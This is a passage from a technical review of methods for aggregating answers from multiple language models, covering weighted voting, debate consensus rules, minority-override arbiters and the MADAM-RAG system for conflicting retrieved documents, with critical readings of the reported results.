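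The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Using models from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies, and the two models with the most correlated errors were Claude and Gemini, at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

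A better voting rule could not reach the 94% accuracy. Kohli's simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so a pair that is easy for people but misleading for models would count as easy. Some "errors" may also be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share, although the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. All the tasks were classification tasks, and the correlation may differ for longer written answers.

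Kohli's models never saw one another's answers, so this is the state of a mixed panel in the blind round, before any conformity. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose debate as a remedy because votes are unreliable when agents have similar biases. They prove, under several assumptions, that debate beats a vote on the blind answers. One assumption is that the agents' responses are independent once the underlying concept is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that strong shared biases can break this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the case debate is meant to remedy.

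### Weighting votes by confidence

A majority vote can do worse than its best member even when errors are independent. Suppose three agents err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79.2% of the time, so following the first agent would be better. Giving each agent an equal vote takes no account of the first agent's greater reliability.

Probability theory supplies better weights. Suppose the question has two possible answers that seem equally likely beforehand, the agents err independently, and agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule adds up the weights

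$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. These weights are called log-odds. The 90% agent has a weight of 2.20 and the two 60% agents have 0.81 between them, so the rule always follows the 90% agent.

A fixed weight for each agent doesn't reflect that an agent can be sure of one answer and unsure of the next. Confidence-weighted voting therefore weights each vote using the agent's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose two agents give one answer with a confidence of 0.55 each, and a third gives another answer with a confidence of 0.95. Adding the confidences keeps the majority's answer, by 1.10 to 0.95. Adding log-odds overturns it, by 2.94 to 0.40. The results differ because 0.55 is barely better than a coin toss, while 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If all three numbers are accurate, the dissenter has about a 93% chance of being right.

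The result depends on calibration, that is, on whether answers given with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. If the two 0.55s are accurate, the dissenter should win only if its "0.95" answers are right more than about 60% of the time. The log-odds rule gives the same weight to a dissenter whose "0.95" answers are right 80% of the time and to one whose "0.95" answers are right 55% of the time, although the second should lose. The rule is also very sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. An agent that reports 0.99 outweighs two others that report 0.95 and 0.80.

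Language models' reported confidences tend to be too high and too similar. *ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) describes an early system in which different models discussed a question and then took a weighted vote. Raw confidences worked less well as weights, so the researchers converted them to five fixed values (1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1). On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, the adjusted vote beat both a plain majority vote and taking the most confident agent's answer. The researchers chose the five values by comparing several settings, and different models or tasks may need others.

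Even perfect calibration doesn't fix correlated errors. Two agents that share a misconception and are each 0.90 confident get a combined weight of 4.39 and outvote a dissenter at 0.95. If their errors always coincide, the second vote adds no evidence, so their combined weight should be 2.20, and the dissenter would win.

Kohli found that weighting each model in the nine-model panel by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. This is unsurprising, since the models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72% and the weights were nearly equal. Across four datasets, the best of the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent simulation. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the plain vote on another. Kohli argues that calibrated confidences would face the same limit but didn't test them. However, a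 confidence that changes with the question provides information that a fixed weight for each model doesn't.

### Voting and consensus compared

Tillmann suggests, based on Arrow's impossibility theorem, that there is no optimal way to combine the agents' answers. Arrow proved that no method of merging individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. But an agent's answer to a factual question is evidence rather than a preference, and one rule can be better than another because it is right more often. Experiments can therefore help determine which rule is best.

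Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven rules while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. In every debate, three copies of one Llama 3 model took on expert roles generated for the question and discussed it under the same basic prompt. Four of the rules are votes, in which each agent reads all the final solutions and judges them, so an agent can vote for a solution other than its own:

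- In simple voting, each agent picks one solution.
- In ranked voting, each agent orders the solutions, and the one with the best combined rank wins.
- In cumulative voting, each agent divides up to 25 points among the solutions.
- In approval voting, each agent approves as many solutions as it likes.

The other three are consensus rules. The agents say in turn whether they agree with the previous message, and the debate ends once more than 50% (majority), more than 66% (supermajority) or all of them (unanimity) agree. With three agents, two are enough for either a majority or a supermajority, so those two rules are nearly the same.

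The table gives each family's average score in per cent. It leaves out approval voting, as Kaesberg and colleagues did, because the agents often approved every solution. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 59% of the approval votes reached the final round without a decision.

| Test | Voting, 8B model | Consensus, 8B model | Voting, 70B model | Consensus, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
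| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude from the 8B model's results that voting suits reasoning tasks, where it leads by 13.2 points on average, and consensus suits knowledge tasks, where it leads by 2.8. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker than the average suggests. The largest gap, on the murder mysteries of MuSR, arose because the 8B model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus rules, and it disappears with the 70B model. StrategyQA shows almost no difference. On the remaining reasoning task, SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, voting did better overall, but consensus did better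 on the unanswerable questions. On knowledge tasks, consensus leads by only 0.7 points with the 70B model.

The rules also changed how long the agents talked. Voting began only after the third round, so debates decided by vote lasted 3.38 rounds on average, while consensus debates lasted 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, more rounds before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the length of the discussion rather than the rule itself.

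By default, one agent proposed a solution and the others mostly refined it. When every agent first had to draft its own solution independently, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average.

### What each rule discards

Suppose that in the treasure chest problem, the lone agent with the correct answer, 595, explains that the two agents who answered 560 subtracted 35 twice. A plain majority vote ignores the explanation. A confidence-weighted vote also counts how sure the dissenter is, but not why, so an agent that checked the sums carefully can get the same weight as one that habitually sounds certain. Ranked and cumulative votes record whether the other agents thought 595 was nearly as good as their own answer, which a vote for a single answer can't show.

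Consensus rules give a model's reasons more chance to affect the outcome, because an objection can change the next message. But if agreement among two out of three models is enough, the debate can end before anyone answers the objection. If the rule requires unanimity, a dissenter can prolong the debate, but the models agree only when one side gives up its answer, which leaves no minority position to report.

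All of these rules also discard the fact that there was a minority. Reporting the vote count would take almost no effort and would be useful, since Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of those where they did not. But the count has to come from the blind round, because debate can remove the dissent without correcting the error, as it did in Shu's study.

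## When a minority should overturn the majority

A split vote suggests that the majority may be wrong, but is not enough reason to follow the minority. Let $q_{\text{min}}$ be the probability that the minority is right and $q_{\text{maj}}$ the probability that the majority is. Overturning the vote changes the expected accuracy on that question by $q_{\text{min}} - q_{\text{maj}}$. On a yes-or-no question, one side must be right, so the minority needs a probability above ½. With more possible answers, both sides can be wrong, so a minority with a 30% chance of being right should overturn a majority with a 20% chance.

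He and colleagues call an override a flip. They score an arbiter by its net gain,

$$\text{net gain} = \frac{CF - WF}{N}$$

where $CF$ is the number of correct flips, $WF$ the number of wrong flips and $N$ the number of all questions, including those on which the agents agreed. Flip precision, $CF/(CF+WF)$, is the share of flips that were correct. Precision alone is a poor target, because an arbiter that flips one obvious case and leaves everything else alone has a precision of 100% and almost no effect.

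### How often the minority is right

In He and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, ranging from school science and arithmetic to common misconceptions. After a blind round and two rounds of debate, they were still split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%). In Shu's study, disagreement had almost disappeared after one round. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since He and colleagues told every agent not to change its answer just because others disagreed.

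The minority was right in 175 of the 686 splits, or 25.5%. This share was lowest on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to (14.0%), and highest on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (47.0%). The vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and an arbiter that chose the minority's answer whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

Even a perfect arbiter would have failed to correct most of the vote's mistakes. The 175 correct minorities account for about 39% of those mistakes, and in the rest no agent ended the debate with the right answer. Ma and Zhang found a similar limit when they sampled 16 solutions to each competition mathematics problem from a single model. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time.

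### A classifier trained on debate records

He and colleagues' arbiter, Minority Sentinel, receives 22 numbers about each split debate:

- Ten describe how the agents argued, such as whether the minority kept its answer in every round, how often it brought new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received.
- Four describe the votes, such as the number of different answers in the blind round.
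- Eight come from an audit by GPT-4o, which reads both sides' reasoning without knowing the right answer. It scores each side from 1 to 5, notes whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic, and counts the agents that switched without a substantive reason.

Gradient-boosted trees use these numbers to estimate the probability that the minority is right. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of simple tests, such as whether the minority received at least two endorsements. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each one to the remaining errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. He and colleagues divided the 686 splits into five parts and made predictions for each part using a classifier trained on the other four.

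The arbiter flips the vote only if the estimate is above a threshold. For each benchmark, He and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and chose the one with the highest net gain, provided that at least 95% of the correct majorities were left in place. The chosen thresholds range from 0.60 to 0.94. If the estimates were well calibrated and every wrong flip replaced a right answer, 0.5 would be the best threshold, so the classifier probably overestimates how often minorities are right.

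| Arbiter | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Flip precision | Correct minorities recovered | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | 100% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | 40.0% | −1.37 |
| Logistic regression on the 22 features | 24 | 12 | 66.7% | 13.7% | +0.68 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | 22.3% | +1.71 |

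Minority Sentinel flipped 48 votes, 39 of them correctly. The net gain is $(39-9)/1754$, or 1.71 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 74.3% to about 76.0%. Because it flips votes cautiously, 136 of the 175 correct minorities still lost. It did best on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where all 11 of its flips were correct, which He and colleagues attribute to how plainly a minority can point out an arithmetic error.

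GPT-4o recovered far more correct minorities when it read the whole debate and chose the answer itself, but it made even more wrong flips. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating agents, which fits the evidence on correlated errors. But the classifier had also learned from splits with known answers and could leave doubtful cases alone, while GPT-4o had no such training and no threshold. When He and colleagues trained a classifier only on GPT-4o's eight audit features, it made 17 correct flips and 7 wrong ones, for a net gain of 0.57 points, so GPT-4o's judgements were useful once the arbiter acted only on the clearest of them.

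### How much of the gain would last

He and colleagues kept the scored splits out of the classifier's training but chose the thresholds using results on those same splits, so the 1.71 points are optimistic. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, the best net gain was 1.08 points. That figure is still slightly optimistic because they picked the threshold, 0.81, after seeing the results.

The gain was positive on all six benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because choosing the best threshold makes a loss unlikely. A high enough threshold flips almost no answers, so it can do almost no harm. The gain on WinoGrande comes from a single flip, the gain on TruthfulQA from three flips, and the gain on CommonsenseQA from three correct flips and two wrong ones. Twenty repetitions with different random seeds all produced gains, between 1.31 and 2.00 points, but they used the same debates and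 varied only the randomness in the classifier's training. He and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and recommend confidence intervals for future work.

He and colleagues present the classifier as an alternative to asking another language model, so the eight audit features raise a different doubt. Their test largely resolves it. Without the audit, the classifier made 32 correct flips and 7 wrong ones, for a net gain of 1.43 points. With only the ten features about how the agents argued, it still gained 1.25 points. These figures also depend on thresholds chosen after the fact, but most of the gain clearly doesn't come from the audit.

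Those ten features could easily be misleading, since an agent that keeps its answer because of its prompt can look much like one that keeps it because it is right. In six of the nine wrong flips, the dissenter was GPT-4o mini, whose role instructions told it to be sceptical of groupthink and to keep its answer unless it found a genuine error in its own logic.

The count of wrong flips may be too high. He and colleagues treat the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong. By that count, the vote was right about as often on split questions (74.5%) as on the others (74.2%), which is odd because models usually disagree more on harder questions. One possible reason is that both sides were wrong in some of the 511 splits. Flipping those votes would replace one wrong answer with another and leave accuracy unchanged. If at least 24 of GPT-4o's 94 wrong flips were of this kind,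 flipping would not have lowered its accuracy overall.

### Comparing the reasoning where it diverges

An arbiter that reads whole debates has to find the decisive step in several pages of mostly identical reasoning. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues describe AgentAuditor, which finds the points of disagreement first. It splits each agent's solution into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing, so the solutions form a tree. At a fork, a language model called the auditor reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, chooses the better-supported branch, and moves on to the next fork.

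In the treasure chest problem, all three agents work out that there are 140 rubies. The correct agent then doubles this to get 280 emeralds, while the other two double it and subtract 35 to get 245. The auditor would only have to compare those two steps. The two agents that made the same mistake share one branch, so the auditor reads the mistake only once. The prompt still states how many agents support each branch. To keep the auditor from relying on that number, Yang and colleagues trained it on forks where one branch led to the right answer, including some cases where most agents had taken that branch and others where few had.

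On GSM8K questions where a minority was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65.35% of the time, compared with 6.70% for an ordinary language-model judge. Where the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.28% of the time and the judge 89.60%. Across four ways of organising the agents and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor beat majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. All the models were small, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains were smaller for the stronger ones. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor improved on majority voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model and by 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest.

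Further tests on open-ended factual questions show why flip precision can mislead. The trained auditor's overrides were right 25.8% of the time on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and 38.8% of the time on TriviaQA. Both figures are below half, compared with 81.2% for Minority Sentinel, yet accuracy rose by 4.38 and 3.50 points. The reported rates imply that the auditor overrode the vote on about 30 of every 100 MuSiQue questions. About 8 of these overrides corrected an error, 3 introduced one, and 19 replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the contested questions may also have had three different answers, and so no majority to overturn.

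Much of this benefit seems to come from the tree. An untrained auditor, using the same agents' answers, gained 2.52 points on MuSiQue and 1.06 on TriviaQA. A judge that read the complete solutions gained a statistically insignificant 0.66 on MuSiQue and lost 1.34 on TriviaQA. But an auditor can only choose among the answers it receives, and for 83.1% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA, no agent had the right answer.

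### Using patterns of agreement

A minority can also win without anyone examining its reasons. In surprisingly popular voting, people answer a question and predict how others will answer. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) defines the winner on a two-option question as the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted on average. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues note in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) that the method can provably find the truth even when experts are in the minority.

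Suppose 60% of a crowd think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% know it is Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% to agree with them. Those who say Canberra know the misconception is common and expect 70% to say Sydney. The average prediction for Sydney is 82%, well above its actual 60%, so Canberra wins.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted this idea to language models without asking any model for a prediction. They looked at the models' answers to many questions and measured how often each model gives one answer when another model gives a particular answer. They call this second-order information. Collecting it requires no answer key. With $a_j$ for the answer that model $j$ gave, the surprisingly popular rule picks the answer $s$ with the highest score

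$$\text{score}(s) = \text{votes for } s \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} P(A_i = s \mid A_j = a_j)$$

The sum is the number of votes that $s$ should get, judging by the other models' answers. (Ai and colleagues first shuffle the options, so that a model's habit of answering "A" doesn't count.)

This rule works badly for language models. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, two of four models are always right on two-option questions and the other two guess. Suppose both guessers get a question wrong. Each reliable model always agrees with its partner and agrees with each guesser half the time, so its expected support for the right answer is $(1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 0.67$. The expected support from each guesser is 0.5. The right answer should therefore get 2.33 votes but gets only 2, so the rule picks the wrong answer.

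Ai and colleagues' alternative, inverse surprising popularity, computes the expected votes as if every model had given a different answer from the one it gave. In the example, the right answer is expected to get 1.67 votes but gets 2, so it wins. In effect, the rule gives more weight to models that usually agree with others. Ai and colleagues prove that if the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed, the right answer's average score is at least as high under the inverse rule as under a plain vote, and lowest under the original rule.

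They also use the inverse rule's outputs as a stand-in for an answer key, to estimate each model's accuracy $p_i$. With $K$ options per question, the best weight for a model's vote is then

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

which is the log-odds weight when $K = 2$. For a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, a plain vote was right on 89.32% of MMLU questions, the inverse rule on 90.01% and the weighted vote on 90.37%. The best single model scored 91.02%, though picking it in advance requires some questions with known answers.

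Models often share mistakes, so two with the same misconceptions will agree often and could gain weight as a result. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cover some dependence between models, and their methods still helped when errors coincided. On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority vote was right 17.23% of the time, the inverse rule 18.66% and the weighted vote 24.79%. But the weights are fixed, so a generally weak model gets no extra weight when it finds the decisive error.

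Related methods use more than the final answers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combines marks from three models partly by using each model's beliefs about the others' judgements, but treats those results as exploratory. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores a response by how much it helps to predict other models' responses. It works on written answers of 300 to 1,000 words, which cannot be tallied in a majority vote.

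### Gathering new evidence, or using a better model

When the record of a debate doesn't settle the matter, an arbiter can ask for more attempts, as *ARBITER* does with a single model. The majority's answer starts with $b_1$ votes and the runner-up with $b_2$, and the model then solves the problem again in two ways. In the first, it states its own interpretation of the problem before solving it, which produces $f_1$ and $f_2$ further votes. In the second, it receives an interpretation drawn from one of the competing answers as a hypothesis, which produces $g_1$ and $g_2$. The runner-up wins if

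$$\ln\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f \ln\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g \ln\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1} > 0$$

The factors $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of new attempts that end in one of the two answers. In one case, the runner-up trailed 4 votes to 18 but led 13 to 8 and 4 to 0 in the new attempts. With both factors at 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61, and the runner-up wins. Cai and colleagues adopted this cautious rule after most of their more direct corrections, such as asking the model to review its answers, lowered accuracy.

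More reasoning from the same model may only repeat its mistake. Ma and Zhang overrode a vote when enough of eight new attempts agreed on a different answer. Attempts that used ordinary reasoning almost never overrode the vote. When the model instead wrote programs and a computer ran them, requiring six of the eight attempts to agree corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. A program can still solve the wrong problem, and Ma and Zhang don't claim to have shown that running the code was itself the cause of the improvement.

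They also tried using attempts from a second model. With help from Qwen3-30B, the accuracy of a weaker model, R1-8B, rose from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a plain vote among Qwen3-30B's eight attempts alone was right 84.0% of the time. He and colleagues don't report how accurate each of their three agents was alone, so the best of them might have matched Minority Sentinel's 76.0% without a debate or an arbiter.

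## How an aggregator model turns a debate into one answer

An aggregator can keep several answers, but it has to select which ones belong in the reply. Wang and colleagues designed MADAM-RAG (Multi-agent Debate for Ambiguity and Misinformation in RAG) to do this.

### One document for each agent

In standard RAG, one model reads all the retrieved documents in a single prompt. It may overlook details in a long prompt and may favour the answer that appears in the most documents. MADAM-RAG instead runs a separate copy of the same model for each document.

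Let $q$ be the question, $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the documents, $L_i$ the agent that reads document $d_i$, and $A$ the aggregator. The debate lasts at most $T$ rounds, and Wang and colleagues set $T$ to 3.

1. In the blind round, every agent answers from its own document: $r_i^{(1)} = L_i(q, d_i)$.
2. The aggregator reads the set $R^{(t)}$ of all the responses in round $t$ and writes an answer with an explanation: $(y^{(t)}, e^{(t)}) = A(R^{(t)})$.
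3. Every agent reads its document again, along with the aggregator's answer and explanation, and keeps or revises its own answer: $r_i^{(t+1)} = L_i(q, d_i, y^{(t)}, e^{(t)})$.
4. If no agent has changed its answer, or if $T$ rounds have passed, the aggregator reads the latest responses and writes the final output. Otherwise the procedure returns to step 2.

The agents read only the aggregator's summary of one another's responses. If the aggregator leaves out an answer, the other agents no longer see it. But the agent that gave the answer still has its document and can repeat the answer in the next round, which helps a minority answer survive.

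With five or six documents and three rounds, the procedure takes about 20 language model calls, compared with one for standard RAG.

### The birth year of Michael Jordan

Wang and colleagues illustrate the system with the Michael Jordan question and four documents. The first correctly gives the basketball player's birth year as 1963, the second correctly gives the professor's as 1956, and the third falsely gives the player's as 1998. The fourth covers the player's college and early professional career but not his birth year.

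In the blind round, the agents answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The aggregator should return 1963 and 1956 and explain which man each year belongs to. The first two agents then keep their answers, since the explanation shows that the question could refer to either man. The third agent's only support for 1998 is its document, and the final output leaves that year out.

Keeping both 1963 and 1956 is fairly easy because the two agents describe different men. Rejecting 1998 is harder because the first and third agents describe the same man, and each relies on one document. The example's explanation for rejecting 1998 is that it contradicts the "correct information" from the first agent, but this assumes that the first document is the reliable one. The fourth agent's response contains a better reason, which is that Jordan won a college championship in 1982 and so could not have been born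 in 1998. Yet the explanation describes this response as not useful.

The aggregator's prompt also includes the example and its solution, so they illustrate the system's intended behaviour but don't test it. They show which year to drop but not how to recognise a false one. For a less famous person, and without a revealing fourth document, the aggregator would have little to rely on except what the model learned in training and how many agents gave each answer.

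### The RAMDocs dataset

To test the system on harder cases, Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions. The questions come from AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset about different people or things that share a name. Each question has one to three right answers, and one to three short web passages support each answer. The researchers then added up to two false documents per question, made by replacing the right answer in a real passage with a plausible wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents.

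A question in RAMDocs comes with an average of 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a right answer, 0.61 support a wrong one and 1.08 support neither. False documents are therefore usually in the minority, which makes RAMDocs easier in this respect than a search whose results mostly repeat the same error.

An output counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no wrong answer from a false document. For the Jordan question, "1963 and 1956" would be correct, while "1963" and "1963, 1956 and 1998" would both score zero. A bare list of the two correct years would score as well as an output that also explains which man was born in which year.

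### Results against a single prompt

Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 questions from AmbigDocs, which tests ambiguity without false documents, and 1,000 from FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is right. They compared MADAM-RAG with three alternatives. In the first, the model answered without documents, and in the second, it read all the documents in a single prompt. The third, Astute RAG, has the model write out what it has in memory, group this and the fetched documents by whether they agree, and choose the most reliable group. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs under strict scoring.

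| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| | Single prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No documents | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| | Single prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
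| GPT-4o mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| | Single prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG did best in all nine comparisons. Its lead over the single prompt was largest on FaithEval, at 15.8 to 19.2 points. On RAMDocs, where the system has to keep some conflicting answers and reject others, the lead was only 1.8 to 5.8 points. The 1.8-point lead, with Llama, is a difference of nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance.

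GPT-4o mini's scores seem to come from fewer than 500 questions. Its score of 2.5% on RAMDocs would be 12.5 questions out of 500, which is impossible, and all twelve of its scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 questions. Its 3-point lead on RAMDocs may therefore be only six questions.

Even at the best score on RAMDocs, about two-thirds of outputs counted as wrong. Many of these were probably partly right, since an output that misses one of three right answers scores the same as one that misses all three.

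### How much the debate itself adds

Wang and colleagues tested Llama with one, two and three rounds, and with and without the aggregator. Without it, the output was all the agents' answers joined together.

On FaithEval, the full MADAM-RAG system's accuracy rose 5.3 points, from 37.8% with one round to 43.1% with three. The one-round version has no debate, since the agents answer without seeing each other's responses and the aggregator merges them. It still beats the single prompt by 10.5 points. About two-thirds of MADAM-RAG's advantage over the single prompt on FaithEval therefore comes from reading the documents separately and merging the results, and a third from the debate.

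The aggregator made a larger difference than the extra rounds, adding 19 points on FaithEval. Without it, the agents' answers were simply joined, and accuracy rose by 21.1 points between the first round and the third. These figures imply that the joined answers scored 3.0% in the first round and 24.1% in the third. The paper's text gives 30.0% for the first round, but adding 21.1 points to that would put the joined answers well ahead of the full system. A first-round score near zero makes sense because the joined answer includes a wrong one whenever an agent has repeated a false document.

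On RAMDocs, the researchers also measured precision (the share of answers in the output that are right), recall (the share of right answers that the output includes), and F1, which combines the two. In the first round, the aggregator raised F1 from 59.8 to 68.6. Over three rounds, its precision rose only from 67.4% to 68.6% and recall tended to fall slightly, so the aggregator removes some right answers along with the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think including a false answer can do more harm than leaving out a true one. But someone who asks about the professor and gets only 1963 has also received a wrong answer.

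### Uneven evidence and more false documents

The number of agents supporting each answer can still influence the aggregator, so it could leave out a right answer that appears in only one document. To test this, Wang and colleagues selected 200 questions with two right answers and no false documents. One answer had a single supporting document, while the other had between one and three. With the single prompt, performance fell by up to 8% as the evidence became more uneven, because Llama increasingly reported only the answer with more documents. MADAM-RAG's performance fell less.

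A second test used 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added one, two or three documents that all promoted the same wrong answer. With three false documents, three agents supported the wrong answer and only one supported each right answer. Scores for the single prompt and Astute RAG each fell 46% as the number of false documents increased. MADAM-RAG also got worse, but it scored higher than both at every level.

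Separate agents help a right answer survive when other right answers have more support. They protect less well against repeated false claims, because an agent that faithfully represents a false document helps the wrong answer as much as the other agents help the right ones.

### Tests with newer models

The three models in these experiments date from 2024, and later studies that use RAMDocs or a similar design mostly measure something else. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) used RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but had them remove contradictory passages rather than answer the questions. Models that judged all the passages directly tended to remove too many. Locating the conflicts one at a time preserved more of the useful evidence.

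*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the system to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. It scored 96.7% under strict scoring on its original benchmark, but a simple rule-based program got every question right because so many of the documents followed fixed templates. On 100 questions without those templates, X-MADAM-RAG scored 30%, below two simpler methods. An oracle with privileged information still scored 100%, which suggests the main problem was extracting the right answer from each document, before any merging.

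A single model can also learn to consider the documents separately. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to judge each document, identify the type of conflict, and only then answer or refuse. On 736 test questions, the trained models had F1 scores of at least 0.826 out of 1 for refusing when the evidence was insufficient, while the untrained ones scored at most 0.429. This is another reason to think that much of the benefit comes from assessing each document before combining them, though it doesn't show that the method would beat MADAM-RAG.

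Models somewhat newer than those Wang and colleagues used still struggled with contradictory documents. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, 2026) reports substantial gaps in how well GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet organise and explain contradictions in long, real web pages.

### Merging answers without a debate

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes an earlier system that merges answers without a debate. Several models, called proposers, answer the question separately. Later layers of models read those answers and write improved ones, and a final aggregator writes the output. Models in the later layers read other models' work, as agents in a debate do, but they have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

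With six open models in three layers, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 51.3% for WizardLM, the strongest of the six. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each reply with a reference reply, so a high score means that the judge often chose the system's replies, not necessarily that they were true.

The aggregator's prompt, as adapted in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), warns that some of the responses may be biased or incorrect and asks for "a single, high-quality answer", whereas MADAM-RAG's prompt asks for all possible correct answers. Given 1963 and 1956, an aggregator could follow the first prompt either by choosing one of the years or by explaining both. *RMoA* (2025), a later variant, is meant to preserve what only some of the models wrote. Its prompt instructs the aggregator to draft a unified answer and then add "unique insights or corrections".

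Majority voting is still the most common way for agents to decide collectively, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026). Whether a merging model does better seems to depend on the question. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), majority votes were competitive with merging models on a yes-or-no task, but the best merging method beat them on competition mathematics and on MMLU-Pro. The proposers' reasoning may be more useful to the aggregator than the vote count when there are more answers to choose from. In the same study, Aya was a weak proposer but an accurate aggregator, so how well a model answers questions doesn't fully predict how well it merges answers.

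### Whether mixing models helps

The original system used different models in the hope that they would complement one another. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested this by replacing the six proposers' answers with six answers from WizardLM alone. With the same aggregator, the WizardLM answers led to a score of 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for the two-layer mixture. The weakest of the six models scored only 25.4% on its own, so mixing them lowered the average quality of the answers the aggregator read.

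Li and colleagues then combined three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, always with the general model as aggregator, and compared them with six answers from the best model for the task. In CRUX, the code test, models predict the input or output of short programs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | MMLU (knowledge) | CRUX (code) | MATH (mathematics) |
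|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the task, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
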